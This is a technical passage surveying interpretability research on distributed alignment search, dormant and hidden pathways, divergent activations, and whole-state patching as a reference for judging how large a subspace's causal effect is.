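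DAS would not converge to the s axis in this network either. The direction with the largest effect is about 30 degrees from the s axis and changes z by 5.4, slightly more than swapping the whole activation does. All of these directions give the same curve of IIA against dimension, with 50% at k = 0 and 100% at k = 1 and k = 2. The curve for the s axis is therefore flat from k = 1, even though a fifth of the effect still goes through the other dimension.

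## Effects that run through pathways the network does not normally use

A subspace can have a high IIA, the share of swaps that give the predicted answer, without being what the network uses to compute that answer. A swap can create an activation vector that the network never produces by itself. Later layers still respond to this vector, and sometimes the swap controls the output through connections that make no difference on ordinary inputs.

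### Disconnected and dormant directions

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this can happen with two kinds of direction. A direction is causally disconnected if changing the activation along it never changes the output, for instance because the next weight matrix maps the direction to zero. A direction is dormant if swapping its values between real inputs barely changes the output, although some other value would change it substantially. The activation along a dormant direction typically varies little between real inputs.

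Neither a disconnected direction nor a dormant one could pass an interchange test alone. A disconnected direction may vary with the input, but nothing later responds to it. Later layers would respond to a change along a dormant direction, but a swap along it leaves its value unchanged. A direction between the two can pass, as the diagonal did in the gender-neuron example. If it makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, a swap changes the dormant activation by cos α · sin α times the difference between source and base along the disconnected direction. On the diagonal, the factor cos α · sin α is one half.

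Makelov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear network whose input is a single number x. The weights (1, 0, 1) turn x into three hidden activations, h = (x, 0, x), and the weights (0, 2, 1) turn these into the output

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

Take x = 1 as the base and x′ = 5 as the source, so the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Now swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which doesn't involve the third unit at all. The difference between the two vectors is (4, 0, 4), and its projection onto this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that to the base gives (3, 2, 1), so

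y = 2·2 + 1·1 = 5.

The same happens for any pair of inputs. The third unit still holds the base value, and the swap adds the missing 4 through the second unit, which is 0 on every real input.

The companion test, which swaps the complement, doesn't reveal the problem either. Keeping the base value along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and copying everything else gives (3, −2, 5), so the output is −4 + 5 = 1, the same as before the swap. By both tests, this direction carries the entire effect and its complement none. Both tests give the same results for the third unit.

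### A dormant pathway in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. One prompt begins with "Mary and John" and another with "John and Mary", and both end with "John gave a book to". The right answer is Mary in both cases. Wang and colleagues had traced how the model produces this answer. Four attention heads (components that move information between token positions) in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last position indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. "Name mover" heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the name that isn't repeated. Replacing one prompt's position signal with the other's should therefore make the name movers copy John instead.

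The MLP (multilayer perceptron) of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and processes each token position separately. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to this task. It expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 hidden activations, and a matrix W_out maps them back to 768 numbers. Whatever its weights are, W_out must therefore map at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations to zero. These dimensions form the null space of W_out and are causally disconnected. The directions perpendicular to them form the row space of W_out.

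Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction in the hidden activations of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for Mary over John, calculated as a difference in output scores. On this scale, 0% means no change, 100% means the preference is gone, and higher values mean the model prefers John. These percentages are not shares of a total effect, because replacing the whole prompt would leave the answer as Mary.

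| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
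| Its null-space part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction inside it removes nearly half of that preference. The null-space check compares this one-direction swap with a swap that uses only the row-space part of the direction. Most of the effect disappears in the second swap, even though the null-space part has no effect by itself. Makelov and colleagues argue that if a direction's effect depends on a component that never reaches later layers, the swap probably uses variation in that component to activate a dormant pathway.

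The residual direction keeps most of its effect under the same check. At least one later component can read each part of the residual stream, so here the "null space" consists of the directions that three name mover heads do not read. Other heads can still read them, which may explain the remaining 13.9%. Two further results support the residual direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that write the position signal are also the only ones whose output along the residual direction depends on the order of the names.

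One control replaced the MLP's weights with random ones. DAS still found a direction in its hidden activations, and swapping it reduced the preference even more than swapping the original direction did. The result therefore depends more on the MLP's position than on what it has learned. An MLP between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it receives the signal from the residual stream, so its hidden activations vary with the signal. Some hidden direction will also write to the stream in a way that the later component can read. DAS only has to combine that direction with one that varies with the signal. This can also happen with more dimensions. Swapping a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the preference by 62%, but only by 17% once the researchers separated its null-space and row-space parts.

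Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where changing the activation along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect vanished when they removed the direction's null-space part or swapped the whole MLP activation. They relate this to the puzzling finding that small weight changes can rewrite a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it. Such an edit can work through a dormant pathway, so we can't infer from its success where the fact is stored.

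### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, accept that such directions are probably common but object to calling them illusions. Their main technical argument is that the null-space check fails on the three-unit network itself. The null space of the output weights (0, 2, 1) is a plane that contains (0, −1, 2) as well as the first unit, so the third unit isn't perpendicular to it. The third unit splits into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With inputs 1 and 5, swapping only the row-space part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues call faithful keeps only 20% of its effect.

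Applying the same calculation to other directions makes the objection stronger. All four directions in this table turn the output from 1 into 5.

| Direction | Hidden activations after the swap | Output with the row-space part only |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 1.8 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 2.6 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 1.4 |

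The supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third unit. The last direction does worst, even though only its swap produces activations that occur on a real input. The third direction passes perfectly because it points along the output weights, but its swap also drives the dormant unit to 1.6.

The 20% figure depends on the length of the row-space part, which is only 0.45. Wu and colleagues use the part at that length and add that rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, would make the loss larger. In this network, however, a swap along the rescaled part restores the full effect, giving an output of 5. The same holds for the other three directions, because a network with a single output has a one-dimensional row space. The check therefore either fails the faithful direction or passes the illusory one. GPT-2's row space has 768 dimensions, so there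 the check can at least give different results for different directions.

Wu and colleagues explain the failure geometrically. Real inputs can produce activations along directions that later layers do not read, so a genuine representation can extend into the null space.

They also question the evidence from GPT-2. The learned MLP direction has an IIA of only 4.2%, while the model solves the task about 91% of the time, so they conclude that the method failed to find any relevant structure. Their own replication gave an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, so anyone who relied on IIA would have drawn the right conclusion. They warn that a percentage reduction in preference can exaggerate an effect. If a model's probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its preference has halved but its behaviour has hardly changed. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but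 it does not apply to this experiment, because GPT-2's average preference corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 and a reduction of 46.7% would lower them to roughly 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large shift for one component when several usually contribute to the task.

The factual-recall result is weaker. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this fits the direction to a trivial program, "return the source's answer", and gives no evidence that the direction would work for other facts.

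Their remaining argument is that a network may have several valid descriptions. If we rotate the first two hidden units of the three-unit network by 45 degrees, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes a unit in its own right, and the network computes

y = x − x + x.

Swapping the first term gives x′ − x + x = x′, as swapping the last one does. Nothing is dormant in this description, since two active terms cancel on every real input. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in GPT-2's MLP, which might also contain two subspaces that carry the signal and cancel. The table can't exclude this, because Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, to a first approximation, a part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the rest moves the output back. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless consider near-perfect cancellation unlikely in every MLP between two communicating components, especially since random weights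 give the same result. They also treat MLPs and attention heads as natural units of explanation, which rules out rotations that mix them.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a learned direction can shift the output consistently on new prompts, even in a component whose ordinary activity contributes almost nothing to the task. Wu and colleagues showed that a large null-space part does not prove that a direction works this way, and that IIA was not misleading in the GPT-2 experiment. Their exchange does not settle whether a high IIA in a trained language model can come from a pathway the model does not normally use.

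### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call an activation divergent if it lies outside the distribution that real inputs produce. Swaps easily create such activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that if every possible swap of coordinates between points in a convex set gives a point in the set, the set must be a box aligned with the axes. For a split into S and R, the corresponding condition is that every natural value of S occurs with every natural value of R.

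In language models, three methods produced activations that were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. The results can still be correct, because this divergence may have no consequences. In the three-unit network, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no real input produces, but the only abnormality is in a unit whose value the rest of the network does not use.

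Grant and colleagues regard a divergence v as harmless to claims about a computation ψ if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x)

for every natural activation x, provided that the claim does not concern the steps inside ψ. This covers more than null spaces. Suppose later layers respond only to the sign of an activation b, while its size rises with another activation, a. Copying a small positive b into an input with a large a creates a pair that never occurs naturally. The output stays the same because b is still positive.

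Divergence is pernicious when it undermines a claim about the natural mechanism by activating a hidden pathway. A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of the paper's examples, a network assigns an input to class A if the outputs of three hidden units sum to a positive number. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. The third unit receives h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄, which is never positive for natural inputs of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now receives 0.5, the other two stay at zero, and the network answers A. Natural class A inputs also produce a score of 0.5, so the divergence cannot be detected from the output alone.

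The same abnormal activation can also have effects only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add to the example a context value that can push the network towards a class C. When this value is 0.9, the altered activation leads to C, although no natural activation would. A researcher who tested only with a context value of 0 would miss this.

To diagnose a divergence, Grant and colleagues collect the natural activations nearest to the altered one and find the main directions in which those activations vary. The divergence is the part of the altered activation that lies outside these directions. They add it to other natural activations and measure how much the output changes. If the change never exceeds a chosen tolerance, they classify the divergence as harmless. This only approximates harmlessness, since no test set includes every context, and they say they have no principled method that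 works for any claim.

Their remedy is to keep altered activations close to natural ones. For each swap, they average the natural activations that have the combination of variable values the swap should produce, and they penalise the altered activation's distance from this average. In the three-unit network the average would be (5, 0, 5), so the penalty would favour the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2 over the other three. On the earlier price-range task with Boundless DAS, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering IIA.

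Another version of the penalty applies only to the causal directions. On a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007. IIA was 0.997 with ordinary DAS and 0.9988 with the penalty. The improvement in IIA was clearer when the learned directions were applied to classes outside the training set. Over 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variance in IIA on these new classes. However, the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and it does not guarantee that no hidden pathway remains.

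### Planting hidden pathways in language models

Nobody knows in advance which swaps in a real model succeed for the wrong reason, so methods for detecting them are hard to evaluate. To get around this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways are inactive on every benchmark prompt but can become active after an intervention. Switching them off shows whether a successful swap depended on them.

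When the model had to choose between "he" and "she", planted pathways that drove neurons outside their normal range supplied most of the decision in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and the type of pathway. On subject–verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal is strong, but 46% to 76% in the two largest models. These experiments show that a high IIA can depend on a pathway the model doesn't normally use, if such a pathway exists and is easy to exploit.

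Distance from natural activations at the site was a poor indicator of whether a swap had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures identified these swaps less well than chance, because the swaps tended to lie closer to the natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter a decision through a hidden pathway, while the real mechanism often needs a larger one. Grant and colleagues' diagnostic procedure gave inconsistent results.

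A common precaution is to check that altered activations stay close to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered activations in Gemma 3 stayed within the natural range of lengths and had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. It also reports similar shifts at a neighbouring control position, where the interventions had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. The control is good evidence against general disruption, but neither check can exclude a specific hidden pathway at the position of interest.

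Liu and Chen propose a test that repeats the swap while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference disappears. When hidden pathways pushed neurons outside their ranges, the test scored a swap that succeeded through the wrong mechanism higher than a genuine success between 82% and 100% of the time (chance is 50%). It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of neuron values was abnormal. Variants that also compared combinations of neurons helped in some models but not in others.

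In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. This suggests that pathways relying on such neurons are rare in practice, but it is weak evidence about pathways that rely on abnormal combinations of activations. When pathways of this second kind were planted, the same threshold detected at most 2.6% of the wrong-mechanism successes.

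Liu and Chen also tried to remedy this in GPT-2 small by penalizing abnormal activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they barred DAS from the directions that normally carry the signal, 92–100% of the remaining successes still went through planted pathways despite the penalty.

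That last experiment is relevant to leakage because it searches the complement for another subspace that controls the output. In GPT-2 small with planted pathways, the search succeeded on 12% to 26% of the pronoun examples, always through those pathways. A researcher could easily have concluded that the original subspace was incomplete. In unmodified Pythia-6.9B, a search that excluded fewer directions succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes relied on neurons outside their normal range. Liu and Chen think the signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, which would be real leakage. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on subject–verb agreement did rely on neurons outside their normal range.

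### Combinations of S and R that never occur

If S and R vary independently over natural inputs, swapping them between randomly chosen inputs creates no unusual combinations. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its own swaps on this basis, since it chooses subspaces that share as little information as possible. It notes that the two parts of the split behind the disputed illusion, by contrast, share a great deal of information. But strong dependence alone does not indicate an illusion. For example, x determines both the third unit and its complement in the three-unit network.

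Dependence can also make the complement itself hard to judge. In the small network, where s and r are always equal, every swap that changes anything creates a pair that no input produces. This did no harm there because the output was a fixed weighted sum. Suppose instead that the output is

z = 2s − 3u, where u = max(0, s − r − 1).

On real inputs s = r, so u is 0 and the output z is 2s. If we run the network on input +1 but copy r from input −1, then s = 1 and r = −1, so u becomes 1 and z falls from 2 to −1, which changes the answer. The complement has a large effect only because the network responds to a disagreement between s and r that never occurs on real inputs.

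This is leakage under the strict interventional definition, although r is irrelevant to what the network does on its usual inputs. The swap also gives misleading evidence about S. Copying s from input +1 into input −1 produces the same abnormal pair, and the answer stays negative when it should become positive. IIA over all four pairs of inputs is therefore 75%, even though z = 2s on every input the network normally receives.

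## Comparing a subspace with the whole activation at the same site

Swapping S alone can create combinations of S and R that no real input produces. Copying the entire activation, or whole-state patching, avoids this at the site because both parts come from the same source input. It also involves no learned directions, so it transfers whatever the network computed at the site and adds nothing from a training procedure. Several benchmarks already include whole-state patching as one of their baselines, but Tanyel and Ayvaz propose it as the reference for any subspace score and compare every subspace's effect with it.

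### The effect of copying everything

The comparison needs a graded output. Let z be the score the model gives the source input's answer minus the score it gives the base input's answer, which equals the log odds between the two. The total effect is

T = z(x_s) − z(x_b),

the change in z when the whole source input replaces the base input. Let G be the change in z from whole-state patching at a particular site. In causal mediation analysis, the framework that *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) uses to survey interpretability research, G is the indirect effect of the input through that site.

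At a complete cut, G equals T. Whole-state patching replaces all the activations at the cut with those of the source run, and everything else the later layers use, such as the weights and the attention mask, is the same in both runs. The later layers therefore produce the source run's output, with log odds z(x_s), and subtracting z(x_b) gives T. Geiger and colleagues state the same equality in their general theory as the condition for a mediator to carry the whole effect of the input. A subspace with an effect larger than T at a complete cut therefore does something that copying the network's own activations there cannot do.

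At a partial cut, however, G need not equal T. It may be smaller, as it was for a single word of the movie review, or larger. In Pythia-410m, copying the activations at the adjective and the verb of a movie review moved the output by 120.3% of T at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, taking it past the source run's output. Researchers therefore have to measure G at each partial cut and should compare a subspace there with G rather than T.

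If the network holds copies of the same information at two token positions, patching one may change nothing even though the network uses both. Tanyel and Ayvaz allow for this with a second quantity, G\*. It is either G or the effect the site adds when they patch it together with one other region of the sentence in the same layer, whichever is larger on the training pairs. Where G\* used a second region, it exceeded G by a median of only 0.002 T.

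### How the effects of S and R add up

Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the source and base activations at the site, and let w be the gradient of z there, which gives the change in z per small increase in each coordinate. (Tanyel and Ayvaz take the gradient halfway between h_b and h_s, where the approximation is most accurate.) To first order, adding a vector v to the activation changes z by w·v. Swapping S adds PPᵀΔ and swapping R adds the rest of Δ, so

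w·PPᵀΔ + w·(I − PPᵀ)Δ = w·Δ.

The two terms on the left are the effects of S and R, and the right side is the effect of the whole activation. The same holds for any number of mutually perpendicular parts, whichever method chose them. If e(S) is the effect of swapping S, the share that leaks through the complement is

1 − e(S)/G.

This measure is 20% in the small network, as before. A positive value means that R normally helps to move the output towards the source's answer, while a negative value means that swapping R moves the output back towards the base's answer. To first order, S alone has a larger effect than the whole activation exactly when the value is negative.

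This rule can fail for a single pair if the network is strongly non-linear after the site. Take the network with z = 2s − 3u, where u = max(0, s − r − 1). Copying s from input +1 into input −1 gives 25% of the total effect, and copying r gives none. In the opposite direction, copying s gives 100% and copying r gives 75%. The averages over both directions are 62.5% for s and 37.5% for r, which add up to 100%. This happens because copying S from the source into the base produces the same activation vector as copying R from the base into the source, and at a complete cut the same vector always gives the same output. The average effects of S and R therefore add up to exactly 100% whenever the test set contains every pair in both orders. For three or more parts, or at a partial cut, the rule remains an approximation.

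### The direction with the largest effect

Swapping along a single direction d of unit length changes z by

(w·d)(d·Δ).

The first factor is the output's sensitivity to movement along d, and the second is the difference between source and base along d. A direction needs both to have a large effect. Let θ be the angle between w and Δ, and let d lie between them at an angle φ from Δ. The effect is then

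|w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||Δ| [cos θ + cos(2φ − θ)],

which is largest at φ = θ/2, halfway between the two vectors. The whole activation has the effect |w||Δ| cos θ, so the best direction exceeds it by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ).

In the small network, w is (2, 0.5). For base −1 and source +1, Δ is (2, 2). The angle between w and Δ is about 31 degrees, and the factor is 1.083.

| Direction swapped | Angle from the s axis | Share of the whole effect | Share of its complement |
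|---|---|---|---|
| s axis | 0° | 80% | 20% |
| Output weights, w | 14° | 100% | 0% |
| Halfway between w and Δ | 29.5° | 108% | −8% |
| Change between inputs, Δ | 45° | 100% | 0% |
| r axis | 90° | 20% | 80% |

Choosing the direction with the largest effect would rule out the s axis, the proposed carrier of the variable. That halfway direction isn't Δ either, though one could argue that the variable lies along Δ because the network's activations only move along that line. Swapping along the halfway direction moves the activations from (−1, −1) to about (1.37, 0.34), which no input produces. Swapping its complement instead gives (−1.37, −0.34) and lowers z from −2.5 to −2.92. This −8% effect arises because the halfway direction pushes s too far and the perpendicular direction undoes the overshoot, not because some mechanism opposes the variable.

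Tanyel and Ayvaz average the products wΔᵀ over many pairs and take the symmetric part of the average, M. The mean effect of a direction d is then dᵀMd. The largest eigenvalue of M is the largest mean effect a single direction can have, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the mean effect of the whole activation. For the small network, the eigenvalues of M are 5.42 and −0.42, which add up to 5. They verified these first-order theorems in the proof checker Lean.

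If every pair involves the same two answers, the gradients at the readout have almost the same direction, and the angle formula holds for the averages. Adding dimensions to S then doesn't raise the maximum. With many different answers, a single direction can have a much smaller effect than the whole activation. Suppose two pairs each differ along a separate axis, and the output responds equally to both axes. No single direction can then carry more than half the average effect. On indirect object identification with twenty names, one-dimensional DAS reached a median of only 0.15 to 0.23 T in each model, but with 16 dimensions it exceeded T in every case. A low share can therefore mean that S has too few dimensions for the variable, rather than that R contains a second copy.

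### How the training loss determines the effect

The cross-entropy loss that DAS normally uses reaches zero only when the model gives the source's answer with certainty. The model is rarely that certain even on the source input, so the loss still favours directions whose effect exceeds T. A squared error between the swap's effect and T penalises overshooting as much as undershooting. CDAS, a variant of DAS from Bao and colleagues, instead trains the swap to reproduce the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens, and measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

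Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one direction with each of these losses at the readout, where T is the exact reference. They tested 1,168 combinations of model and task, using fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and tasks ranging from grammatical agreement to facts about cities. Training with each loss started from the same three random directions. With cross-entropy, DAS had an effect significantly above T in 1,103 combinations, and the median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 T. With the squared error, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. The medians for CDAS were 0.91 to 1.06 T. Since only the loss differed, these results are strong evidence that the excess comes from the training objective.

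The geometry also explains why the excess is so much larger than in the small network. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the readout direction and the average change in the activation was 79.7 degrees, so most of the change is perpendicular to the direction that affects the answer. At that angle, the formula gives a factor of about 3.3. In the thirteen models that don't cap their output scores, the angle on the training pairs predicted the largest achievable effect with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. Cross-entropy DAS achieved medians of 76% to 97% of the maximum.

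DAS may exceed T because T is too low, rather than because the learned effect is too high. If the source differs from the base in a second feature that favours the old answer, copying the whole activation would include that feature, while a well-chosen direction would leave it out. In the published agreement pairs, for instance, the subject's noun changes along with its number. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these pairs so that only the number changed, and DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task.

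Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the excess either. On RAVEL's held-out prompts, DAS exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. A shift common to all inputs generalises just as well as the network's own mechanism, so we can't tell them apart by testing on held-out data. When the test sentences had a different construction from the training sentences, the excess often disappeared, but mainly because no single direction could exceed T any longer.

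Large subspaces have the same problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained swaps that copied everything at the readout except one learned direction, and these exceeded T in 1,129 of 1,149 cases. Even that single direction pushed the output back.

Restricting where DAS may search would reduce the excess. Suppose a site has 2,048 dimensions and the search space contains only the average change in the activation plus seven random directions. If θ is 80 degrees, the largest possible effect falls from 3.38 to about 1.03 times the whole activation's effect, because a small random subspace contains little of w, the other component of the halfway direction. This restriction requires the average change to be a reasonable guess at where the variable lies.

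### Excess effects inside the network

Most sites inside a network are partial cuts, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured G at one site for each region of the sentence at every second layer, across 78 tasks in the six smallest models. The difference between the inputs reached 18,221 of these sites. At 16,489 of them, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.14 T. At 4,300 sites, DAS moved the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when combined with patching another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

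Much of the excess depends on attention. An attention head weights each earlier position by how well its activation matches a query from the current position. If the site's weight is near zero, little information from it reaches the current position. Whole-state patching raises the weight only if the difference between the inputs includes something the head responds to. A learned direction can raise it anyway by combining part of that difference with a direction the head is sensitive to. This is the same mechanism as the halfway direction, with the head's matching score in place of z.

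To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps but froze every later attention weight at its value in the base run. Freezing removed 58% of the total excess of DAS's effect over that of whole-state patching. Whole-state patching kept 90% of its own effect, so freezing doesn't simply suppress every effect. At the verb of a movie review in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, whole-state patching moved the output by 0.09 T and DAS moved it by 0.86 T. With attention frozen, DAS moved it by only 0.09 T.

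The loss target also matters. A squared error with T as its target still gave effects a median of 0.09 T above G, because a partial cut normally produces only part of T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz used each site's own G as the target for the same loss, the effects followed G closely. CDAS has the same problem because its target is the output of the complete source run. It also moved the output at most of the sites where whole-state patching could not.

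Swapping along a single direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, even when the direction is not trained. Outside indirect object identification, swapping along the difference between the two classes' average activations gave 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, and swapping along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. Swapping along the direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. The first-order theory is less reliable inside the network than at the readout. DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention, so the theory can't serve as an upper limit inside the network.

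### Rereading the CausalGym ranking

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a single direction, using 29 grammatical tasks and the Pythia models. In one task, "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators" by "are". The score is the change in log odds after a swap. For each method, the score was taken from the region with the largest average effect in each layer, then averaged over layers. DAS scored highest at every model size. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, it scored 9.95, and linear probes came second with 3.42.

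Arora and colleagues suspected that much of DAS's lead came from its access to the model's outputs during training. To test this, they replaced the correct answers with arbitrary words, so that "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give", and subtracted each method's score on this task from its original score. In the largest model, this left DAS with 2.48 and probes with 3.79. The control shows that DAS can learn an arbitrary task, but it doesn't measure the size of the network's own effect at a particular site.

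Their appendix also reports scores for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided each method's score by the whole-state score and found that DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as much as whole-state patching, depending on model size. DAS scored higher in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size. The other six methods scored higher than whole-state patching in only 112 of 1,740 entries, usually by very little. On one task, which requires choosing between "ever" and "never", the smallest model is right only 38% of the time. Whole-state patching scored 0.10 on this task and DAS scored 5.50. The model had hardly any usable information about the answer at these sites, but DAS still found a direction that changed the answer.

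Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source inputs, which affected 19 of the tasks. Fixing this in the five model sizes they re-ran raised the difference of class averages from 58–78% of whole-state patching to 96–98%, while DAS stayed at 1.9 to 3.7 times whole-state patching. Part of DAS's lead over the simpler methods therefore came from the bug, and the rest is the amount by which it exceeds whole-state patching at the same sites, so neither part is evidence that DAS located the variables better.

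The benchmark's account of how information moves through the network is better supported. In one task, "No" at the start of a sentence makes "any" the right continuation later. Arora and colleagues inferred from their map of Pythia-1b that the negation passes from "No" to the word "that", then to the auxiliary verb and then the main verb. Whole-state patching has its largest effects along the same path. But DAS also moves the output by 1.1 to 1.4 T at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching moves it by at most 0.06 T. Freezing attention removes at least 97% of this DAS effect. A researcher who used DAS alone could easily conclude that the model still relies on "No" in those layers.

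### The sentiment direction at 109.8%

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that carries sentiment. They trained DAS on the score difference between positive and negative continuations, a quantity with no upper limit. In Pythia-1.4b, swapping this one direction moved the output by 109.8% of the difference between the outputs for a positive and a negative review. Swapping a direction found by logistic regression moved it by 71.1%.

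Tigges and colleagues' code swaps the direction at every position in a layer, which is a complete cut, so whole-state patching there gives exactly 100%. A score of 109.8% would make the complement's contribution about −10%. Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code and got 114.7% for the same model, but with only a few dozen test prompts, the uncertainty range was 85.0% to 137.4%. Of the seven models they tried, only Pythia-410m stood out, at 198.8%, and its range excluded 100% only without a correction for small samples. Tigges and colleagues also trained the direction by swapping it at the adjective alone, so the loss did not act directly on the site where they measured the score. The published number is therefore consistent with no excess over 100% and is much weaker evidence than the CausalGym results.

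### Why accuracy can hide the excess

IIA doesn't measure the size of an effect, so the s axis and the halfway direction both score 100% in the small network, although one leaves 20% of the effect in its complement and the other overshoots by 8%. Accuracy also failed to show any difference between DAS and whole-state patching in 317 of the 1,103 language-model readout cases where DAS exceeded T, because both methods got every test pair right.

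When whole-state patching gets some pairs wrong, the excess can raise accuracy. DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 of the readout cases. Inside the network, it was more accurate at 8,800 of the 16,489 sites with an excess, where the median accuracy was 0.33 for DAS and 0.16 for whole-state patching. A gain in IIA over the whole activation can therefore result from the excess. The gain can also be legitimate when, as in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, copying the whole activation changes variables that should stay the same.

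### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following check for any reported effect e of a learned subspace.

1. Measure G\* at the same site, with an uncertainty interval over the test pairs. At a complete cut it equals T and needs no separate measurement.
2. Report e/G\*. If its interval lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the training objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
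3. If e is reliably above zero but G\* is not, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

In every case they also repeat the swap with attention frozen. The check takes at most five altered runs per test pair at a site, plus some runs on the training pairs to choose the second region for G\*. It needs no gradients and works for directions found by any method. Their examples from Qwen2.5-0.5B show how the results can differ, with all effects given as multiples of T. The first four rows use a movie review, and the last uses a sentence about a doctor that ends in "I felt very".

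| Site | e (DAS) | G\* | e/G\* | e with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 0.43 |

A researcher who ranked the sites inside the review by e would put "cherished" in layer 10 first, but far more of the effect passes through "sweet" in the network itself. Freezing attention changes nothing at the readout because no attention layer comes after it. The ratio of 0.62 in the first row may reflect leakage through the complement, but it could also arise because G\* can include an effect that the site produces only together with another region, while e comes from a swap at the site alone.

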